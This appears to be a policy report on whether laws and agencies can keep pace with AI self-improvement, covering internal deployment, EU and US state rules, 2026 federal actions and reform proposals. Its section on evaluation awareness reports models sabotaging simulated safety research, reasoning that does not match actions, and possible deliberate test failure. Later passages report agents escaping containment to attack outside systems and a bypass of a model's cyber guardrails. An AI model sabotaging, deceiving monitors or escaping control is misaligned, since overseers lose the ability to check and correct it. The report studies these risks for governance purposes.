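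Outside experts would notice late because they have little to examine until a model is released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists what normally follows a release: user reports, independent analysis, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Internal use produces none of these. A forecaster who plots the scores of public models would see the old trend continue while the company's internal models improved faster. An expert who suspected this would have no model to demonstrate to a minister or a journalist, which is also why Ord expects public opinion to move late.

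Companies announce some of what their unreleased models achieve, as OpenAI did with its mathematics manuscripts in October 2026. These announcements can alert people quickly, but companies choose which results to publish and when.

The internal version of a model may also be more dangerous than the public one. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that companies may let these versions change experimental code or start training runs. Testing the public version would not show what the internal one can do with those permissions.

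### What researchers expect companies to keep

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

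The study's more cautious count includes only the 20 participants who clearly addressed whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave more qualified answers, such as that it would vary by company. The figure of 17 may be higher than ten because it covers a broader expectation that includes government use.

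In 12 interviews, participants expected secrecy because a released model would help competitors, which was the most common reason given. Ten participants mentioned scarce computing power. This directly affects the training loop, because chips used to serve customers cannot also generate training material for the next round. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Six thought companies would hold models back for security or to stop others from copying them.

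Ten participants, however, mentioned the need for revenue and investment as a reason not to hold models back. A start-up founder argued that a company that has to raise another $20 billion every year cannot afford to hold back a model. Seven participants thought a government might stop a company from keeping such a model to itself, and three doubted that companies could keep their advances secret for long.

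A company could satisfy its investors without releasing its best model. One PhD student expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. If a company did this while repeatedly training AI systems on their own improved outputs, the public would see only a model trained on those outputs, not the stronger system that produced them.

Field and colleagues did not choose the 182 people they invited at random, and they found ten of the 25 they interviewed through personal contacts and recommendations, so these numbers cannot be read as a poll of the field. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers for some of the counts. The interviews are more than a year old. Since then, companies have kept releasing strong models while holding back stronger ones, so both sets of reasons seem to influence them.

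In seventeen interviews, participants also raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, and that regulation would lag behind. Participants were divided on "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. One participant objected that a limit could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency.

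### What counts towards a compute threshold

Lawmakers have to decide which models to watch before anyone knows what those models can do, so several laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. California's law sets a threshold ten times as high and adds a revenue test.

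Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that trains a model on private synthetic data must count the computation used to generate that data, including samples it discarded. In the earlier example of a round, all 64 attempts at every problem would count. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

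Other parts of the process do not have to count:

| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff a better method | No |

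The exclusion for teachers could matter a great deal to a developer near the threshold. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and then runs rounds on it that each take 3.1 × 10²³, as in the example with four correct attempts per problem. The seventh round takes the total past 10²⁵. The company could instead stop after six rounds and use the improved model to teach a new one, pre-trained from scratch with another 8 × 10²⁴ operations. On a literal reading, the new model's total is only about 8.3 × 10²⁴, although it has learned from everything its teacher gained in those six rounds.

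The Commission might reject that reading, because its general rule is to count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. It also treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a company cannot restart the count by giving each round a new name. But the guidelines allow estimates to be off by 30%, which at the threshold is almost as much computation as ten of these rounds use.

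The exact count hardly matters for the leading companies. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a later version of the essay that set out the loop, estimates that post-training alone took about 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4. A model trained with that much compute is over the European threshold whether or not its developer counts every sample. The more serious weakness is that a model crosses the threshold only once, so ten or a hundred further rounds on the same model would not trigger another notification based on compute. The developer must keep assessing the model's risks, and reassess them when its capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper note that the developer itself decides which changes are material.

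A model can also become more capable without any more training, because its users give it more inference compute. By a rule of thumb in Ord's original essay, each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with

10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 operations

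The model's training compute is a tenth of the European threshold, but it would perform like a model trained with more than 60 times the threshold. Ord warns that many ways of using extra inference compute stop helping well before a factor of 10,000, so this example is closer to an upper limit than a typical case.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls such improvements "non-model gains". It cites an inference method that made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Better tools and scaffolds can have similar effects, and so can data the developer never had, such as a government's classified files. Developers try to anticipate these gains when they test a model before release, but they cannot predict everything others will build with it.

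Thresholds are still useful because they are an easy way to find the companies that build the largest models. Those models also benefit from extra inference compute, so they usually remain the most capable. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its training compute, but it would first have to find out what an unreleased model can do.

### Whether EU oversight begins only at release

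Ord wrote in 2025 that the loop would push a model over the European threshold, but that such a model requires oversight only when a company places it on the EU market. Parts of the AI Act support the second claim. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place them on the market, and its definition of such a model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. A separate article exempts research, testing and development work on models not yet on the market or in service.

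A developer may have to notify the European Commission of a model before the model exists. It has two weeks to do so once it has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train the model, or once it knows that it will. Companies allocate chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. The Commission also says in its public answers to common questions that developers must notify it "when developing a model with systemic risk". In its view, the duty to assess risks covers the model's whole life, starting with pre-training.

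So Ord's claim is too strong for a model that a company intends to sell in Europe. But an early notice contains little that would reveal a fast loop. The developer must give the estimated number of operations, to two significant figures, and explain how it made the estimate. It includes test results only if it disputes the classification. Kwon and Casper add that the detailed report is due when the company places the model on the market.

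Ord's claim is harder to judge for a model that a company never intends to release. The Commission treats using a model internally as placing it on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes the software behind a company's chatbot might qualify. It is less clear whether a model that only designs its own successors would, since customers will use the successor.

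Pistillo identifies another way the Act could cover internal models. A model needs tools and permissions to do useful work inside a company, and adding them turns it into what the Act calls an AI system. If staff in the EU use that system, the company has arguably put it into service for its own use. In that case, a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats the model inside the system as placed on the market. However, the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A company could claim that exemption for a model that only does AI research, but the claim would be weaker if the same model also wrote code for products or helped the legal department.

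It is also unclear how courts will interpret use "in the Union". If a company restricted its best model to staff in California but sent the model's results to colleagues in Europe, another provision, on output used in the EU, might still apply. Pistillo regards the treatment of internal deployment as an open question, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The EU may learn early that a company is training a very large model for sale, but it is disputed whether the EU has a right to learn about a model that the company keeps for internal use.

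### California and New York

Laws in the American states of California and New York are more explicit, and both mention internal use by name. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to assess and manage the risk of catastrophe from using their own models internally, including loss of human control. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027.

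Kwon and Casper compared the two laws as they stood in January 2026:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every quarter, confidential | Every quarter, confidential |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Register of developers | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for covered employees | No |
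| Independent checks on what companies report | No | No |

The summaries are the closest thing in any of these laws to a regular view of unreleased models. However, they cover risks, and companies do not have to hand over the underlying test results. Important duties also depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", but neither law defines that word or specifies which changes to a model would require a new summary before the quarter ends. In one quarter, a company could complete three 30-day rounds, and in the worked example its best model would become 3.4 times as capable.

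Because the summaries are confidential, a state official might learn something alarming that the public and most experts don't know. That could still help the government act sooner. But if action required a new law, the official would have to persuade legislators and voters who had not seen the evidence.

No federal law fills the gap. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill two senators introduced in September 2025, would let federal officials demand a company's code, data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper found that its penalties would apply only once a company released a system externally, and that officials would already need to know which company to ask.

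### What companies still do not have to report

Neither the EU nor the two states require the figures that would best reveal a working loop:

| Fact | Closest existing duty | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Generation time | EU notice when a model reaches 10²⁵ operations | The dates of later rounds, and the gain from each |
| Share of research that AI does | EU code of practice: describe how a model has helped to develop other models | A number, measured the same way each time |
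| Capability of unreleased models | State summaries of risks from internal use | Test scores, and someone to check them |

Following the code of practice in the second row is one way developers can show that they comply with the AI Act. Pistillo quotes a clause quite close to Ord's concern, which requires companies that sign the code to describe, in general terms, how they intend to develop a model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. A frank answer would reveal a plan to run the loop. But the description is part of the report on a model that the company is placing on the market, and the company does not have to state how long a round takes.

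Some of this information exists because companies chose to publish it. Anthropic has estimated how much of its research Claude leads, and METR's assessment of the company covered its pace and its recent training runs. A company can stop publishing such figures at any time, and might be most tempted to stop when they become alarming. Companies can also define the share of research that AI does so differently that their figures can't be compared.

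### When the model suspects a test

Even a company that reported everything might not know how its model behaves outside tests. Researchers call a model *evaluation-aware* if it can tell a test from real use and adapts its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely during tests. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could seem harmless in testing and act differently afterwards.

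The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test especially relevant to internal deployment. The model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, and the researchers observe whether it sabotages safety research. In tests that included Claude Mythos Preview, AISI found that every model could reliably distinguish these scenarios from records of real use when asked to. A model might never do this without being asked.

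The ability to recognize tests also does not show that a model behaves better when it suspects one. To find out, researchers would need to know how often the model suspects a test, both during tests and in ordinary work, and whether it then acts differently. If a model suspected a test in 95 of every 100 test cases, the other five would provide little evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect one.

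Evaluation awareness makes low scores on capability tests less reliable than high ones. A model could fail on purpose, but it cannot fake a correct proof or a working program, so a high score remains good evidence of ability. Outsiders could therefore trust a report that an unreleased model had become dangerous more than a report that it had not.

Developers also rely on monitoring their systems at work, typically by having one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. This works less well if the reasoning does not match what the model does. AISI gave models a work history in which they had already reasoned about sabotage. In the cases where the models continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match its actions 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI did not know why. AISI's *How AI systems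 are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

A developer may learn of an incident after outsiders do. The National Law Review describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI's test agents attacked outside systems, and OpenAI detected the attack only after one of the targeted companies had begun tracking it. A 72-hour reporting deadline does not shorten that kind of delay, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed.

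## How long laws and agencies take to react

*Response time* is the time between an AI system gaining a dangerous new ability and a measure binding on companies taking effect. In that time, a government has to notice the ability, decide on a measure and put it into force. Ordinary legislation takes one to four years for the last two steps alone. In June 2026, the US government completed all three steps in less than a week, but the measure lasted only 18 days and its legal basis was disputed.

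### From first draft to binding duty

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft contained no duties for general-purpose models, although OpenAI had presented GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, almost a year earlier. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. On 11 May 2023, two committees of the European Parliament voted to add duties for what they called foundation models. The member states gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024. Under Article 113, the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began a year later.

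The Parliament took about five months to notice the technology, counting from the release of ChatGPT, or almost three years counting from GPT-3, which was also public. Lawmakers seem to have needed a popular product, not just a published result, before they acted.

California was faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, the governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill by Wiener, SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53 took effect almost 23 months after that first bill was introduced.

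| Law | Deciding | Putting into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from the Commission's proposal | 37 months | 14 months | 51 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose models, from the committee vote | 12 months | 14 months | 27 months |
| New York's RAISE Act, from its introduction in March 2025 | 10 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| California's SB 53, from its introduction | 9 months | 3 months | 12 months |

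(The figures are rounded, so the parts don't always add up exactly.)

Companies need some of the months between a law's approval and its taking effect to prepare, and officials need them to turn general duties into usable instructions. In Europe, 14 months were barely enough. The code of practice for general-purpose models was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months because technical standards were not ready. The dates for general-purpose models did not change.

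### The export-control letter of June 2026

In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with guardrails meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. An American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the guardrails, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

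Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. It could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted all of them on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had by then pledged to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. They also describe an effect on OpenAI, which at the government's request first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved.

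The government noticed quickly because Fable was public, so people outside Anthropic could attack its guardrails and report what they found. If Anthropic had kept the model for its own researchers, the government might have had nothing to react to. The letter could in principle have applied to such a model, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, whom Lutnick exempted for Mythos 5 only on 26 June. A similar letter could disrupt a company's internal research if officials knew which model to name.

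The letter's legal basis was weak. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export-control statute and on rules about foreign military intelligence. But according to Mondaq, the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had advised companies three times since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

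Acting quickly also meant explaining less. Anthropic said the letter did not specify the security concern. In a statement quoted in AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

### What Washington did in 2026

The year's federal response began after Anthropic announced in April that it would limit access to another of its models, Mythos Preview, because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this alarmed officials who had previously opposed most regulation. President Donald Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May, postponed it over fears that it would hold back American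 companies, and signed a weaker version on 2 June. The earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to examine a new model before release, and the final order cut this to 30.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), binds federal agencies, not AI companies. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. The White House finished the system in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The system was the government's planned response to Mythos Preview, and the public could not read it four months after the model was announced.

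In September, after several companies' AI agents attacked outside computer systems, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. Trump rejected the idea. AP reported that on 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* quotes his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

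On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. According to the text, quoted at length in ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism.

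On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump did not say what powers it would have, though Clayton said it would review existing law and consider what Congress might do.

In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

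AP (2026) reported on 8 November that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report to it informally. This might speed up decisions, since test results would reach the president's staff sooner. It could also make the results less trustworthy, if officials with a political interest in them can pressure the people who run the tests.

On 3 December, the companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines. They will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

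| Federal measure | Does it bind AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | No, only federal agencies |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Yes, until the government lifted it on 30 June |
| Testing system, August | No |
| Accord, 29 September | Not directly, and it has no enforcement mechanism |
| Task force, 4 October | No, and its powers are unstated |
| Dates for the accord, 3 December | No |

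The accord may have some indirect legal force. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks such a public promise. The commission's chairman sits on the new task force, but Trump did not name the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The commission would have to prove that a company had broken its promise, and the accord sets no minimum for what an auditor must examine. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have no uniform rules and much less power than the companies they assess.

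As of December 2026, only the EU and California have binding rules in force that were written specifically for leading AI developers. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

A new Congress sits from January 2027, with Democrats in control of both houses. The newsletter Transformer judged in November that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. If Congress introduced one in January and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, the law would take effect around the start of 2028, or in November 2028 on the RAISE Act's timetable.

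Whether that would be soon enough depends on when AI research is automated, and forecasts differ. The think tank IFP cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who expect full automation by 2028, and a simple METR model in which AI can do more than 99% of the research by 2032.

### How far AI moves while a law is under way

METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a law or rule takes t months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in that time.

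| Process | Months | Doublings | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order that takes one month | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2-fold |
| SB 53 | 12 | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| RAISE Act | 22 | 6.1 | 69-fold |
| EU duties, from the committee vote | 27 | 7.5 | 180-fold |

A 180-fold increase from METR's current figure of 27 hours would bring the task length to about 4,900 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person.

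This extrapolates a recent trend a long way, and the result is very sensitive to the doubling time. With the older figure of about seven months, which IFP still uses, the increase over 27 months would be only 14-fold. If faster self-improvement cut the doubling time to 1.8 months, the increase would be about 33,000-fold over the same period, but still only 1.5-fold over the one month needed for an order. Faster self-improvement therefore widens the gap between governments that can use existing powers and those that must first pass a law.

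Task length actually rose about 45-fold over those 27 months. GPT-4 had a time horizon of four minutes when the Parliament's committees voted in May 2023, and GPT-5, released five days after the duties began in August 2025, had a horizon of three hours. The increase was much smaller than 180-fold, but still far more than anyone drafting the text could plan for in detail.

However, danger does not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model that goes from one-minute to ten-minute programming tasks has improved tenfold but may still pose no threat. A much smaller improvement could matter more if it lets a model complete the last difficult step of a cyberattack. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, so the trend is weak evidence of how much models could help with, for example, biological weapons.

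Danger also depends on who can use a model and how well others can defend themselves. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos 5 with guardrails. When researchers found a way around those guardrails, the public model became more dangerous within a day, although its time horizon had not changed. A model becomes less dangerous when its company repairs the guardrails or software makers fix the flaws it could exploit. The 180-fold figure indicates how outdated a law's assumptions about AI may be when the law takes effect, but it does not measure how much harm the delay allows.

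### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

People worried about slow regulation long before language models. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. Society can easily change the course of a new technology but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, since some will be wrong.

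The cases above show both sides of the dilemma. The Commission wrote its 2021 draft early and left out the kind of model that soon mattered most. Lutnick acted late, after Fable's release, and Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

Later writers called this mismatch in speed the *pacing problem*, a term used in the subtitle of a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant and colleagues. (The term does not refer to deliberately slowing AI development.) In a recent example from Congress, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of a House task force on AI, according to Duball. The task force had published them less than two years earlier, in December 2024.

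The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has argued that the law lags less often than this picture suggests, because general laws usually cover new technologies without amendment. Breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not the intruder uses AI, and the June executive order directs prosecutors to give such cases priority. But those laws punish people after the harm is done, and they do little about an unreleased model that nobody has misused.

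Training AI systems repeatedly on their own improved outputs could worsen Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and the technology is hard to control once it is widespread. Society normally learns what a technology does as it spreads, in time to correct problems, though late and at high expense. The public can't learn this way about a model that stays inside a company while it improves, so governments could know too little to regulate it until it is too late.

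### Can governments be fast enough?

Governments sometimes act within days, and not only on AI. The American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the type's second fatal crash. It needed no new law because it already had the power to ground aircraft. But the first crash had happened more than four months earlier, and most of the delay came from recognising the danger.

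Emergency measures are also easy to undo. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an order that used a wartime production law to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A statute takes longer to pass but is harder to repeal, so emergency measures may be less able to restrain a process that continues for years.

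Governments can also make bad policy by reacting in haste. IFP warns that if AI causes serious harm before governments have prepared, public pressure could lead to crude measures such as a general ban on new data centres, which would block useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

Another reply is that new abilities have to spread before they do much damage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on how quickly people and organisations adopt it, which has been slow for earlier general-purpose technologies. If a model could do an accountant's job, employers would still have to buy it, connect it to their records and learn to trust it before it replaced their accountants, and governments could respond in the meantime.

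This argument is convincing for most economic effects. It is much less convincing for cyberattacks, where one user with one model may be enough to carry one out, and it fails if the model acts on its own inside the company that developed it. IFP recounts that the OpenAI agents that attacked outside systems in July 2026 were copies of unreleased models that had broken out of the closed environment meant to contain them.

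The most promising way to deal with slow lawmaking is to decide in advance. A law can set a condition that no model yet meets and impose duties that begin automatically once one does. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations already works this way, and the Commission can adjust it without repeating the full legislative process.

Suppose outsiders need two months to notice a gain in capability. If lawmakers then begin a 27-month process, the response takes 29 months, during which the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles about eight times. If a suitable rule already exists and an agency can apply it within a month, the response takes three months, which is less than one doubling. Noticing the gain takes two of those three months, so in this case earlier disclosure by companies would shorten the response more than faster lawmaking would.

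But someone has to choose the right condition years ahead, and a poor choice can miss important changes. For example, a compute threshold doesn't capture how much a model improves after crossing it.

### Dean Ball's doubts about standards

In February 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* against imposing federal safety or security standards on leading models for now. He thinks officials would probably design them badly and make safety practices worse. He accepts that the United States has no such standards, and no specific limits on what companies may do with systems that emerge from recursive self-improvement.

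He adds that waiting has value. More advanced AI will change which standards are technically possible, and better understanding of it will change which ones are desirable. A rule written today might require companies to keep using a testing method that will soon be useless.

Ball takes this position while expecting fast progress. Even in his conservative scenario, noticeably better models appear every month or two, and in his most extreme one, AI reaches superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years of the start of serious automation. In the conservative case, a law that took as long as SB 53 would arrive 6 to 12 models after its introduction. This supports his view that detailed requirements would soon be out of date, but it also weakens the case for waiting. A government that waits until it understands the technology will still need a year or more to legislate, and by then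 the technology will have changed again.

Ball instead wants private auditors, under public oversight, to check whether companies follow their safety plans. California's law requires companies to publish their own plans, but no independent body checks whether they follow them. Ball compares this to a country that made companies publish accounts but had no auditors. Finance already uses private auditors under public oversight, and he puts their average fees at less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue.

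The September accord adopted part of this idea, but not the common standards that make financial audits meaningful. An accountant checks a company's books against accounting principles that a private body writes and a federal regulator oversees. The AI companies have so far agreed only to develop standards together, so an auditor hired by 31 December may have little to check them against except their own promises. Audits could still reveal problems sooner, but someone would eventually have to write the standards that Ball thinks policymakers are not ready to write.

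He also compares official standards mainly with trust in the companies. June showed a worse alternative, when the government trusted Anthropic until officials became alarmed, then gave the company 90 minutes to obey an order without giving a reason or a standard for lifting it. If the government had written even an imperfect rule beforehand and left it open to revision, the company would have known what it had to fix.

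## Proposals for acting earlier or slowing development

Some proposals would help governments notice gains in AI capability sooner. Others would set rules in advance for responding to those gains, but such rules are useful only if officials find out in time that they apply. The most disputed proposals would slow development itself, so that AI changes less while governments respond.

### Reports and auditors inside the companies

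In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask governments to consider making companies report a standard set of figures to officials and independent auditors. The 22 researchers include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the idea has some support inside the companies it would apply to.

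| What officials need to know | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| Could progress feed on itself? | How research spending divides among staff, experiments and AI labour, and how far training runs hold up progress |
| Has it begun to? | The share of research contributions AI makes, and how fast algorithms become more efficient |
| Are people still in control? | How the company decides to widen internal use, who oversees it, and any incidents |

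The spending figures would help show whether a shortage of experiments limits progress, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from public data. If companies also reported generation times, as Ord proposes, those times would be the most direct sign that a loop is speeding up.

Reports would have to be frequent. Chan and colleagues calculate what might happen once AI does all AI research, using averages of three earlier estimates. If software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. By then a doubling takes about 15 days, so a quarterly report would be badly out of date when it arrived. The estimates are very uncertain, and the range around one of them includes both progress that slows down and progress that speeds up sharply. A law could allow for either by requiring a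 report after every round instead of every three months.

Because a company also writes its own reports and chooses its own definitions, Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators could test models before companies use them internally, or could work inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already bases inspectors at nuclear power plants. An auditor based at an AI company could see when a training run finished and ask what the new model was for.

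Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These promises are weaker than a law because the companies can end the arrangement or limit what the evaluators publish. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the best evidence from the resulting report.

Even a voluntary disclosure can show outsiders how far a company's unreleased models are ahead of its public ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives results for three unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, came out on 9 November and scores 179.4. Anthropic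 therefore had a higher-scoring model in September than the one it released in November, and the public learned of it in December.

### Deciding in advance

Earlier warning helps little if legislators then need a year to choose a response. Some legal scholars advocate *radical optionality*, which means giving governments the information, staff and powers they would need to act quickly in the future, without committing them now to particular restrictions.

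Chan and colleagues suggest that governments write emergency plans for a loss of control or a sudden shock to employment, and rehearse them in war games. They also suggest that governments and data-centre operators agree on procedures for pausing particular AI research jobs. In June, the export-control letter led Anthropic to switch two models off for everyone. With a procedure in place, officials might be able to stop a company's automated research without cutting off its customers' access to its models.

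Powers prepared in advance can also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. A power that applied to any company past a published threshold would be harder to misuse than one that let an official pick the company, as Lutnick did in June.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a conditional rule. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. A company might have to move computing power away from agents that design new training methods, but could keep selling its existing models. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster under this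 rule than it does today.

IFP leaves the levels to later analysis. Its 23 recommendations are mostly preparatory, and none would let an agency stop a training run. They include a transparency law, clearer roles for federal agencies, and at least $84 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which would advise senior officials directly. OpenAI plans to spend about that much on compute every 15 hours in 2026. IFP chose measures that would be worth having even if automated research proved harmless, which makes them easier to pass but leaves the hardest decision for later.

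The choice of threshold is already causing problems. California and New York use 10²⁶ training operations to define the models their laws cover. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train, and often far less. Kaplan adds that algorithms are improving so quickly that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. Anthropic has been asking legislators since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. That would help for a while, but a condition based on what models can do would remain useful for longer.

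### Making each new model wait

Researchers call it *pacing* when developers deliberately limit the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. Six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree on how much AI capability could grow each year.

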